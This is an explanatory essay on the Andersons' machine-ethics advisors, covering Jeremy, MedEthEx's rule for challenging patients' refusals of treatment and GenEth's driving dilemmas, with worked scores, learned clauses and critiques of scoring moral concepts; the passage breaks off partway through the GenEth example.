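# Learning explicit moral rules from examples: the Andersons' ethical advisors and the limits of scoring moral concepts

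## What were the ethical advisors meant to do, and what ideas do they rest on?

Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that the machines behave acceptably towards people. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have built small programs for this purpose since 2004. Most of them learn from examples. An ethicist enters dilemmas with the answers that ethicists agree on, and the program derives a general rule that yields those answers. MedEthEx gave advice on patients who refuse treatment, EthEl handled medication reminders for the elderly, and GenEth helped ethicists find rules for any domain. The rules are explicit, so people can read and dispute them. But the Andersons had to describe each dilemma in small whole numbers, usually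 from -2 to +2, and critics doubt that such numbers can represent moral concepts.

### Machine ethics and the case for advisors

In the introduction to *Machine Ethics* (2011), Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. Someone pushing an ordinary vacuum cleaner is responsible for where it goes, but a robot vacuum cleaner steers itself, and nobody can supervise its every move without losing the benefit of having it. Their best example is a demonstration video of a simple reminder robot. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of her pills. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows she is being watched. The robot also promises to remind her of her favourite show, though it has no evident way to judge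 when something else should take priority over a promise. One can criticize all of this without assuming that the robot is intelligent.

In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that most people at the turn of the century took machine ethics for science fiction. The Andersons therefore kept to practical problems. They wanted evidence that a system can raise ethical concerns well before it is fully autonomous, that a program can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. They also had a philosophical aim, which they pursued with the computer scientist Chris Armen in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). They wanted to solve the problem, older than computers, of how to decide what to do when duties conflict. This aim explains more of the advisors'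 design than the worry about robots does.

The Andersons also wanted principles that a machine could state. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine programmed not to cheat the bank or the customer, from explicit ethical agents, which calculate the best action from an ethical theory much as a chess program calculates a move. Susan Leigh Anderson aimed for the explicit kind. In her view, people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behaviour by a principle that they find reasonable.

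The Andersons nonetheless began with programs that only give advice. Anderson and colleagues gave several practical reasons for this. An advisor can be built for a select group of people in a limited set of circumstances. The public will accept it more easily because people still make the decisions. Its users can supply the facts of the case, which would be hard for a machine to gather. And where ethicists disagree, the decision can be left to the user. Susan Leigh Anderson thought another reason was more important, according to the introduction to the 2011 collection. Before a machine can act on moral principles, someone has to settle whether its own interests count, which is very hard. That question doesn't have to be settled for a program that only advises people on how to treat other people.

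These are sensible reasons, but users who supply the facts also make a good part of the moral judgement, because they have to decide how much harm a refusal will do or how free a patient's choice is.

Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes two programs by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren that leave the verdict to the user. Truth-Teller compares two cases about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons on each side, and SIROCCO finds the parts of an engineers' code of ethics that bear on a problem. The Andersons wanted their program to reach a verdict itself, at least where ethicists agree on one.

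### Jeremy, the utilitarian calculator

Reaching a verdict requires an ethical theory, and Anderson and colleagues considered only theories about which action is right, not theories about what sort of person to be. They set four requirements. The theory must be consistent, so that the same action in the same circumstances is never both right and wrong. It must be complete, giving an answer in every dilemma. People must be able to follow it, and its answers must agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

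The Andersons started with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It holds that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Bentham thought of this as arithmetic, so the theory was an obvious candidate for a computer program. The program, Jeremy, appeared at a workshop in 2004, according to the project's *Machine Ethics* website.

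For each action and each person affected, the user of Jeremy picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) through neutral (0) to very displeasurable (-2), and one of three likelihoods: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. (Goodall gives a fuller formula in which the duration of the pleasure is a third factor; the 2006 description has only two.)

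Suppose that Nora can spend the evening at a concert with a friend or at home with her brother, who is ill.

| Person affected | Concert | Staying home |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Friend | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | -1 × 0.8 = -0.8 |
| Brother | -1 × 0.5 = -0.5 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Jeremy would recommend the concert. Suppose, though, that Nora promised her brother last week that she would stay. The promise has no column of its own, so it can affect the result only through somebody's feelings. Even if the brother's disappointment at being left is rated at the bottom of the scale and very likely (-2 × 0.8 = -1.6), the concert still scores 0.8, the same as staying. The theory therefore counts both actions as right, though most people would give the promise more weight.

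Anderson and colleagues were happy with the theory's arithmetic. They thought a machine might follow the theory better than people do, since it can calculate strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every available action. They gave up the theory because it failed their last requirement. Most ethicists hold that it permits violations of individual rights whenever the total is high enough, for instance killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and Anderson added in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), a later article for general readers, that what people deserve depends on how they have behaved, whereas a utilitarian considers only future consequences.

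After dropping the theory behind Jeremy, the Andersons still treated intensity, duration and the number of people affected as relevant, but they combined all three into a single level for each duty. Their later programs use these levels as scores, so a score of -2 for harm can mean severe harm to one person or lesser harm to many.

### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

The Andersons turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross and his book *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross denied that any single principle underlies all our obligations. He proposed several prima facie duties: obligations that hold unless a stronger obligation overrides them in the case at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this notion the most innovative element of his theory. Ross's list has seven entries:

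- fidelity: keep your promises and agreements;
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done;
- gratitude: return favours;
- justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights;
- beneficence: do as much good as you can;
- nonmaleficence: cause as little harm as you can;
- self-improvement: develop your own abilities.

Ross's theory accounts for Nora's promise through the duty of fidelity. Ross also treated doing good and avoiding harm, which a utilitarian adds together, as separate duties. He considered the duty to avoid harm stronger, which fits the common intuition that one may not kill one person to save five.

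Ross advised people to rely on intuition when duties conflict, and gave no other way to decide between them. Anderson and Anderson give an example. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clear their overflowing gutters today. As you leave, a friend rings to say that her car has broken down and she needs a lift, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to clear the gutters, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to do either. The Andersons objected that people may have no intuition about such a case, or may have different ones, and that they will tend to give the most weight to whichever duty suits them.

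Anderson and colleagues argued that without a decision procedure the theory can fail all four of their requirements, including consistency, because one duty can make an action right while another makes it wrong. That seems too strong. A prima facie duty counts for or against an action without settling whether it is right, so two duties can support opposite actions without contradiction, just as two pieces of evidence can support opposite conclusions. Their objection that the theory is incomplete is better, since a person who has the list of duties may still not know what to do. Ross had considered this objection. According to the lecture notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, he claimed only that his list was accurate as far as it went, and he did not accept that the lack of a deciding principle was a defect. That answer may be enough for a human reader, but a programmer needs a procedure for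 deciding between conflicting duties.

For their first attempt at a procedure, the Andersons chose a smaller theory from a narrower field, the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice match duties on Ross's list. The fourth, respect for autonomy, reflects the move away from medicine in which the doctor decides and the patient complies. A patient's decision counts as fully autonomous only if the patient sufficiently understands the condition and what will happen without treatment. The decision must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of drugs or irrational fear. Like Ross, Beauchamp and Childress give no rule for resolving conflicts between the principles.

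Choosing biomedical ethics had practical advantages. It involved four duties instead of seven, one member of the team knew the field, and health workers usually have the information they need to judge how far an action satisfies each duty. Biomedical ethicists also agree on particular cases more often than other applied ethicists do. Anderson and Anderson say this is because the field grew out of pressing problems in hospitals and people had discussed many actual cases. The method needs such agreement, so medicine was a reasonable place to start, but success there is weak evidence about fields in which ethicists disagree.

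### Learning the procedure from agreed cases

The way to fill the gap came from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose method of reflective equilibrium is to adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. As Anderson and Anderson summarise his 1951 paper on the subject, one generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, and repeats the process until the principle agrees with intuition.

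Anderson and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They find or invent dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action. A learning program abstracts a principle from those cases. They then test the principle on new cases and refine it where its answers differ from the ethicists'.

This gives machines a modest role. Ross left the weighing of duties to the intuition of the person facing the dilemma, who may have something to gain. The Andersons rely instead on the intuitions of experts who have nothing at stake and who judge easier cases than a user may bring. Whether experts deserve this trust is a separate dispute. Ross might have accepted the approach, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he thought ethics should take its data from what reflective, educated people believe about right and wrong, much as a natural science takes its data from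 the senses. The Andersons' routine is narrower than Rawls's method in one respect, because it changes only the principle and keeps the experts' verdicts fixed, while Rawls also allows a good principle to lead people to give up a judgement about a case.

The first program to use Ross's theory was called W.D., after his initials. Goodall describes it as trained on test cases, using whole numbers for how far an action keeps or breaks each duty and expert judgement as the standard. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), a survey of logic-based work in the field, describes W.D. as already applying inductive logic programming, the technique behind MedEthEx and its successors.

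### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a type of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples plus background knowledge. The rules are Horn clauses, which here are if-then rules with one conclusion and any number of conditions, all of which must hold for the rule to apply. Several clauses with the same conclusion express "or", because the conclusion follows if any one of them applies.

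For example, the program might have to learn the relation "X is a grandmother of Z". Its background knowledge is that Ann is the mother of Beth and Bob, Beth is the mother of Cal, Bob is the father of Dee, and Cal and Dee are under ten. The positive examples are (Ann, Cal) and (Ann, Dee), and the negative examples are (Ann, Beth) and (Cal, Ann).

Consider first the rule that X is a grandmother of Z if X is somebody's mother. It covers both positive examples, which makes it complete. But it also covers (Ann, Beth), a negative example, so it is not consistent. A stricter candidate is

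grandmother(X, Z) ← mother(X, Y) and mother(Y, Z)

This clause covers no negative example, so it is consistent, but it misses (Ann, Dee), because Dee is the child of Ann's son. A second clause repairs that:

grandmother(X, Z) ← mother(X, Y) and father(Y, Z)

Together the two clauses are complete and consistent. In general, given background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, the program looks for a set of clauses H such that B and H together imply everything in E⁺ and nothing in E⁻. The programmer usually narrows the search by declaring which conditions may appear in a clause.

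A rule can be complete and consistent but still wrong. The rule "X is somebody's mother and Z is under ten" also covers both positive examples and neither negative one, yet it makes Beth the grandmother of her own son. Adding (Beth, Cal) as a negative example would eliminate this rule, but until somebody thinks of doing so, nothing in the examples favours the right rule over it.

The Andersons' programs learn the relation "is ethically preferable to", which holds between two actions, each described by its scores on the duties involved. Anderson and colleagues chose ILP largely because they did not know what form the relation between duties would take. They could not say whether the duties form a ranking, even a partial one, or whether some groups of duties behave differently from others. They judged that a sum with a fixed weight for each duty would not be expressive enough. (Dyoub and colleagues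 describe MedEthEx as computing such a sum, but the principle its builders published is a set of clauses without weights.) Horn clauses also allow a principle's consistency to be checked automatically, and they make background knowledge easy to inspect and update. Dyoub and colleagues add that ILP can generalise from a handful of examples, which matters in ethics because agreed cases are scarce, and that people can read the result, which matters because they want reasons.

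## How did MedEthEx learn when to challenge a patient's refusal?

MedEthEx, short for Medical Ethics Expert, applies inductive logic programming to one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. Forcing the treatment is not an option, so the health worker must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Badgering someone who has thought the matter through is disrespectful. But people also refuse treatment because they are frightened, depressed or misinformed, and a health worker who simply accepts such a refusal may be letting them down.

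### The scores and the 18 cases

The dilemma involves nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Justice, the remaining principle on Beauchamp and Childress's list, plays no part in it. Anderson and colleagues gave every score a meaning specific to this dilemma:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The health worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
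| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | The health worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve it | Not available |
| -1 | This action will probably cause some harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The health worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
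| -2 | This action will probably cause severe harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | Not available |

Autonomy is always at stake in this dilemma, so it never scores 0, and nobody forces the treatment on the patient, so it never scores -2. Anderson and Anderson explained that they needed degrees because supporting a decision that is fully the patient's own differs ethically from supporting one that may not be, just as allowing great harm differs from allowing a little.

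Two actions with five possible scores on each of three duties would give 15,625 combinations, but only 18 are possible here. The two actions always get opposite scores for nonmaleficence and beneficence. If the treatment would prevent severe harm, trying again scores +2 for nonmaleficence and accepting the refusal scores -2. If it would prevent some harm, the scores are +1 and -1, and if it would prevent none, both are 0. Beneficence is scored in the same way. For autonomy, trying again always scores -1, and accepting scores +1 or +2 depending on how autonomous the refusal is. There are therefore three possibilities for nonmaleficence, three for beneficence and two for autonomy, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

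Subtracting the scores for accepting the refusal from those for trying again describes each case more briefly. The difference is 0, 2 or 4 for nonmaleficence, 0, 2 or 4 for beneficence, and -2 or -3 for autonomy. A positive difference is a reason to try again, and a negative one is a reason to accept.

The scheme leaves out much of even this narrow dilemma. Trying again to persuade the patient gets full credit for the harm the treatment would prevent, however unlikely the patient is to agree. In the scheme, treatment never does harm, so a patient who refuses an operation because of its risks fits none of the 18 cases unless the user subtracts the risks before choosing a score. In two of the 18 cases, the recommended treatment would neither prevent harm nor do any good.

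### Learning one case at a time

In their conference paper *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained the program on a sequence of cases and built its rule from conditions they called "favors". Each condition requires that a single duty favour either the first action by at least a certain margin or the second by no more than a certain margin. It therefore sets either a minimum for a reason supporting the first action or a maximum for a reason against it. Both kinds of condition rest on the idea that a preferable action stays preferable if the reasons for it grow stronger or the reasons against it grow weaker.

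Training started from a rule with no conditions, under which any action is preferable to any other. This rule is complete because it covers every possible positive example. It is also useless, because it makes trying again to change the patient's mind preferable to accepting the refusal, and vice versa.

In the first case, a patient refuses an antibiotic out of irrational fear, although the infection will probably kill him without it. The health worker should try again to change his mind. Trying again scores 4 higher than accepting the refusal on nonmaleficence, 4 higher on beneficence and 2 lower on autonomy. The verdict supplies a positive example, in which trying again is preferable to accepting, and a negative example, in which the two actions are swapped.

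The starting rule covers the negative example as well, so the program has to specialise it, which means adding a condition or tightening one. It looks for the least specific specialisation, the smallest restriction that excludes a negative example. Suppose that it begins with nonmaleficence. The mildest condition requiring that duty to favour the first action has a margin of 1:

*The first action is preferable if nonmaleficence favours it by at least 1.*

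Trying again meets this condition, while accepting the refusal does not. A margin of 4 would have separated the two examples equally well, but it would have limited the rule to cases where severe harm was at stake. No example so far requires that limit, so the program leaves it out.

The second case has the same infection and the same antibiotic, but this patient refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid him to take medication. Here the health worker should accept the refusal, even though the patient will probably die, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body. The rule now gets the case wrong, since harm still favours trying again by 4. What separates the two patients is autonomy, which favours accepting by 2 when the patient is irrationally afraid and by 3 when he is acting on settled beliefs. The program can repair the rule by restricting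 the existing clause and adding another:

*The first action is preferable if nonmaleficence favours it by at least 1 and autonomy favours the second action by no more than 2; or if autonomy favours the first action by at least 3.*

After two training cases, a rule of this form already settles 15 of the 18. It covers all nine fully autonomous refusals and the six doubtful ones in which harm is at stake. In the other three cases, the refusal is doubtful but will cause no harm, and the rule makes neither action preferable. Filling this gap requires verdicts about patients who could lose a benefit but would not be harmed. Anderson and colleagues finished the training with three more cases.

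### The four-case run and its principle

*An Approach to Computing Ethics*, which the same team published in the same year, reports a different training set. It has four cases instead of five. The religious refusal is among them and the irrational fear of antibiotics is not. The often repeated result that four cases were enough comes from this article. Besides the religious refusal, Anderson and colleagues used these cases:

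- A patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medicine that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The decision is less than fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again.
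- A patient has a large benign growth on his face, and other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it. He refuses simple and safe surgery because he is resigned to being an outcast, and the doctor believes that depression explains the refusal. Surgery could transform his life, so the doctor should try again.

The table gives the differences in each case, this time as the preferable action's score minus the other action's:

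| Training case | Preferable action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | Accept | -4 | -4 | 3 |
| False rumours | Accept | 0 | -2 | 2 |
| Cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | -2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0 | 4 | -2 |

With the actions swapped, the same four cases served as negative examples. The program learned four clauses, each of which sets a lower bound for the difference on every duty. A bound of -4 excludes nothing, since no difference can be lower. Without those empty bounds, the first action is preferable if any one of these holds:

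1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. nonmaleficence ≥ -1, beneficence ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -1
3. nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ -2
4. beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ -2

Under clause 1, the health worker in this dilemma accepts a fully autonomous refusal whatever the consequences. Under clause 2, the health worker also accepts a refusal if it will lead to no harm and the patient will lose at most a modest benefit. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, the health worker tries again when any harm will follow (clause 3) or the patient will lose a great benefit (clause 4). Anderson and colleagues summed up the principle by saying that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

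MedEthEx compares the difference on each duty with a separate bound. It does not add the duties together, although *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), like Dyoub and colleagues, describes it as computing a weighted sum. A sum with fixed weights could not reproduce its verdicts.

MedEthEx turns a user's answers to a questionnaire into scores, then tests whether either action is preferable to the other under the principle. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, a patient refuses, for religious reasons, an antibiotic that would prevent fairly minor complications. Accepting the refusal scores 2 lower than trying again to change his mind on nonmaleficence, 2 lower on beneficence and 3 higher on autonomy. MedEthEx advises accepting because that action satisfies clause 1 of the principle, while trying again satisfies no clause.

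The next table applies the principle to all 18 cases. Each row covers two cases, one in which the patient's refusal is fully autonomous and one in which it is not. The numbers show which clauses produce each verdict.

| Harm the treatment would prevent | Benefit it would bring | Fully autonomous refusal | Less than fully autonomous refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2) |
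| None | Some | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2), training case |
| None | Great | Accept (1) | Try again (4), training case |
| Some | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Some | Some | Accept (1) | Try again (3), training case |
| Some | Great | Accept (1) | Try again (3, 4) |
| Severe | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Severe | Some | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Severe | Great | Accept (1), training case | Try again (3, 4) |

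The health worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals, and challenges seven of the other nine and accepts two. No clause supports the opposite action, so the principle is complete and consistent over the set. It also gives the right answer for the patient with the irrational fear of antibiotics, whose case is in the last row and was not in this training set.

### How far four cases reach

MedEthEx got 14 further answers from four, but eight of them follow from common sense. If every difference in a new case is at least as favourable to an action as in a case where that action was right, the action should be right in the new case too. Anderson and colleagues point this out about clause 1, whose bounds are exactly the differences in the religious refusal. If a doctor must accept a fully autonomous refusal that will end in death, the doctor must also accept one that will end in a rash.

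The same reasoning settles four more cases. If the doctor should accept the refusal based on false rumours when a modest benefit is at stake, the doctor should also accept it when nothing is at stake. If the doctor should challenge the patient with cancer, where some harm and some benefit are at stake, the doctor should also challenge a doubtful refusal when the harm is severe, the benefit is great, or both.

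For the remaining two answers, the program had to go beyond its evidence. Both concern a doubtful refusal that will lead to harm but no loss of benefit. The training set has no such case, because every case in it that involves harm also involves an equal level of benefit. Clause 3 comes from the case of the patient with cancer, who faced both harm and a loss of benefit, but the program kept the condition about harm and dropped the one about benefit. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their program tends to restrict as few duties as it can, and that other sets of clauses would also cover every positive case. They call some of what the clauses cover "somewhat speculative". They argue that the program can assume an answer until a counterexample turns up and then revise the clause, which they take to be in the spirit of reflective equilibrium.

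This is a reasonable defence of a learning method, but it means that the program contributed only two guesses to the 14 answers, both of which the Andersons judged to be right.

Anderson and Anderson also believe that the principle, though implicit in the judgements of ethicists, had "never before been explicitly stated". That may be true of the exact wording, but the general idea was familiar. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, the bioethicists whose judgements the Andersons relied on, are known for the view that a patient needs to meet a higher standard of competence when refusing treatment would be more dangerous. MedEthEx applies a similar idea to patients who are already competent, treating a flaw in the decision as more serious when the patient has more to lose. Unlike a sliding scale, the principle never allows a fully autonomous decision to be challenged, however high the stakes. But the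 user judges whether a decision is fully autonomous, and may well be more demanding when the patient could die.

### Where the verdicts came from

The verdicts came from Buchanan and Brock's book *Deciding for Others* and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. The Andersons themselves matched the book's judgements on similar cases to scores. The same judgements then served as the standard for the 14 remaining cases, so the agreement there shows that the principle reproduces its source's judgements but is not independent evidence that those judgements are right.

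*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the related objection that MedEthEx cannot learn from two ethicists who disagree, because it needs a definite verdict on every training case, and so it approximates the advice its own trainer would give. If one ethicist would accept the refusal based on false rumours and another would challenge it, the same pair of actions is both a positive and a negative example, and no rule can both cover it and leave it uncovered. The Andersons avoided the problem by choosing cases on which they thought ethicists agreed, so the objection matters only to the extent that they overestimated that agreement.

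In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) dispute the scores themselves. Their example comes from the Andersons' later work on a system that can notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. The Andersons scored notifying as a violation of autonomy, and Hooker and Kim found no justification for this in Buchanan and Brock's book beyond the two bioethicists' expert opinion. On Hooker and Kim's account, one person violates another's autonomy only by interfering with what the other has a coherent plan to do. A patient's preference that the overseer not know isn't such a plan, so notifying the overseer doesn't violate autonomy merely by going against that preference.

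The same argument would count against the -1 that MedEthEx gives for trying again, because a doctor who raises the subject again leaves the patient free to refuse again. The Andersons could reply that pressure from other people is one of the external constraints that make a decision less autonomous, and that a doctor who keeps returning to the subject exerts such pressure. I find that persuasive for a third or fourth attempt but much less so for a second, and MedEthEx gives them all the same score.

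### What the result shows about harm and benefit

Anderson and colleagues thought the learned principle confirmed Ross's ranking of the duty to avoid harm above the duty to do good, because any harm is enough to justify challenging a doubtful refusal, whereas a lost benefit has to be great.

Yet the health worker never has to choose between avoiding a harm and providing a benefit in any of the 18 cases. The treatment prevents harm, improves the patient's life, or does both, and each of these is a reason to try again. At most, the cases allow an indirect comparison of harm and benefit by setting each against the same doubtful refusal. Some harm outweighs that refusal, but some benefit does not.

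Even that comparison has very little support, because a rule that treats harm and benefit alike also fits all four training cases. Under this rule, the doctor accepts every fully autonomous refusal. For a doubtful refusal, some harm or some benefit counts as 1 and severe harm or great benefit counts as 2, and the doctor challenges the refusal if the total is at least 2. The refusal based on false rumours has a total of 1, so the doctor accepts it. The cancer and the facial growth each have a total of 2, so the doctor tries again. The rule differs from the learned principle in only one of the full 18 cases. When a doubtful refusal will lead to some harm and no loss of benefit, the learned principle favours a challenge, while this rule favours acceptance.

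The article gives no example of that case, but an invented one is a patient who refuses a vaccine against a mild illness because of false rumours. The vaccine would prevent some harm without making the patient's life better than it is now. Under the learned principle, the doctor should try again. If the patient already has the illness and refuses a medicine for the symptoms because of the same rumours, the doctor should accept the refusal. Some people will see a moral difference between preventing a few bad days and relieving them, but it is a weak basis for a general claim about harm and benefit. The levels of harm and benefit also have no common unit, so "some harm" may be worse than "some benefit" is good.

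The training cases also don't clearly separate the two duties. Anderson and colleagues count the cancer patient's earlier death as a harm and the somewhat longer life the patient would have had as a lost benefit, although both refer to the same few months of life.

Ross's own claim, in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), concerned the duty of "not injuring others". His examples are killing one person to keep another alive and stealing from one person to give alms to another. In both, someone harms one person for the sake of another. By contrast, a doctor who accepts a refusal injures nobody, and only one patient is involved. Beauchamp likewise defines nonmaleficence as avoiding causing harm, and his scheme with Childress places preventing harm under beneficence. Anderson and Anderson later stated Ross's insight more broadly, as the view that it is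 worse to cause harm or allow it than not to help. The broader version fits MedEthEx better, but it drops the distinction between injuring people and failing to protect them, on which Ross's examples depend.

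## How does GenEth build its own list of features and duties?

Before MedEthEx was trained, the Andersons chose its three duties and fixed the levels of each, so the program only had to find the balance between them. Developing a principle for another field would have meant making the same choices again, before seeing which distinctions the cases needed. Anderson and Anderson (2014) moved these choices into the training itself with GenEth, their general ethical dilemma analyzer. GenEth starts with no features, duties or ranges of scores. It acquires them in a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters one case at a time and names the features that make one action preferable. The Andersons published a longer account in 2018.

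GenEth still assumes that the morally relevant aspects of an action come in degrees, and that for each one there is a duty to either maximize or minimize it. An ethicist who thinks a moderate amount of something is best cannot enter that directly. For example, a robot carer can neglect a patient by giving her too little attention or pester her by giving too much, so the ethicist would have to split attention into two features.

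### Features, duties, actions, cases and principles

GenEth represents everything with five kinds of entity:

- A feature is a morally relevant aspect of an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A positive whole number gives the degree to which the action has the feature, and a negative one the degree to which the feature is absent.
- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. Its score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. For a duty to maximise, the score equals the feature's number. For a duty to minimise, the sign is reversed.
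- An action is a list of scores, one for each duty.
- A case is a list of differences between two actions' scores. A positive case subtracts the scores of the less preferable action from those of the preferable one, and a negative case subtracts them the other way round.
- A principle is a set of clauses, each of which gives a lower bound for the difference on every duty.

Anderson and Anderson give an example in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. A patient refuses medication, and a robot can either notify an overseer or not. Not notifying lets some harm happen but respects the patient's autonomy, so it scores -1 on the duty to minimise harm and 1 on the duty to maximise respect for autonomy, written (-1, 1). Notifying scores (1, -1). If the ethicist thinks preventing the harm matters more in this case, the positive case is (1, -1) minus (-1, 1), which is (2, -2).

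With n duties and m clauses, the principle has this form, where p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂, Δd is the difference on duty d, and each v is a bound that the program has to learn:

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

MedEthEx's principle has the same form, but in GenEth the number of duties and the minimum value of each bound can change during training.

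Anderson and Anderson defend these plain lists of numbers against two weaknesses that the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan had pointed out in such representations. The first is that the same fixed set of attributes must describe every object. GenEth avoids this because its list grows and shrinks with the cases. The second is that rules can mention only those attributes. The Andersons reply that ethical principles don't seem to need anything more, such as relations between features, but six or seven cases can't establish that claim about ethics. The Andersons also leave time and probability off the list because, in their view, these affect the value of a feature but are not features themselves.

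### Six driving dilemmas

The Andersons demonstrate GenEth on assisted driving. A driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the question is whether the car should take control. They use six cases:

- Clear lane: there is an object ahead, and the driver moves into another lane, which is clear.
- Drifting: the driver has been going in and out of the lane with nothing visible ahead.
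- Hospital: the driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital, and the navigation system has a hospital as its destination.
- Hay bale: a driver travelling alone starts to brake for a bale of hay and can't change lanes. A vehicle close behind will run into the car if it brakes suddenly.
- Fast driver: the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason.
- Pedestrian: there is a person in front of the car, which can't change lanes. The driver hasn't begun to brake, and it is almost too late.

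The finished list has five duties, all to be maximised: collision prevention, lane keeping, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The table gives scores and differences in that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave control with the driver | Preferable action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane | (1, -1, -1, 0, 0) | (1, -1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
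| Drifting | (1, 1, -1, 0, 0) | (1, -1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, -2, 0, 0) |
| Hospital | (0, 0, -1, 1, -1) | (0, 0, 1, -1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, -2, 2) |
| Hay bale | (-1, 0, -1, 0, 2) | (-2, 0, 1, 0, -2) | Take | (1, 0, -2, 0, 4) |
| Fast driver | (0, 0, -1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, -2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, -2, 4, 0) |
| Pedestrian | (0, 0, -1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, -1) | Take | (0, 0, -2, 0, 2) |

In the clear-lane case, the two actions differ only in autonomy. Presumably the car would also have changed lanes, so taking control would only overrule the driver. Other scores are harder to understand. Hitting the pedestrian scores -1 for harm, while being hit from behind near the hay bale scores -2. Hitting the pedestrian also doesn't count as a collision, apparently because the Andersons reserve that feature for damage to vehicles.

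### Learning from the first four cases

For the clear-lane case, the ethicist names only collision prevention, lane keeping and autonomy. The positive case is therefore (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, -2). All scores so far lie between -1 and 1, so differences can run from -2 to 2. Like MedEthEx, GenEth starts with a rule that every pair of actions satisfies, in this case a single clause with all its bounds at the bottom, (-2, -2, -2). It then raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers the negative case. Raising the bound on autonomy by one step is enough, which gives (-2, -2, -1), or more simply:

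*autonomy ≥ -1*

The drifting case adds the positive case (0, 2, -2) and the negative case (0, -2, 2). The current rule gives the wrong answer, because leaving a drifting driver in control satisfies it and taking control does not. GenEth goes back to (-2, -2, -2) and raises the bounds again. With lane keeping and autonomy both at -1, the clause excludes both negative cases. It still covers the clear-lane case, but it can't cover the drifting case, in which taking control costs 2 on autonomy. The program therefore opens a second clause, again with all its bounds at the bottom, and raises them until this clause covers the drifting case and no negative one. Here the bound on lane keeping has to go up to 1, because a bound of 0 would let in the reversed clear-lane case. The rule is now:

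*lane keeping ≥ -1 and autonomy ≥ -1; or lane keeping ≥ 1*

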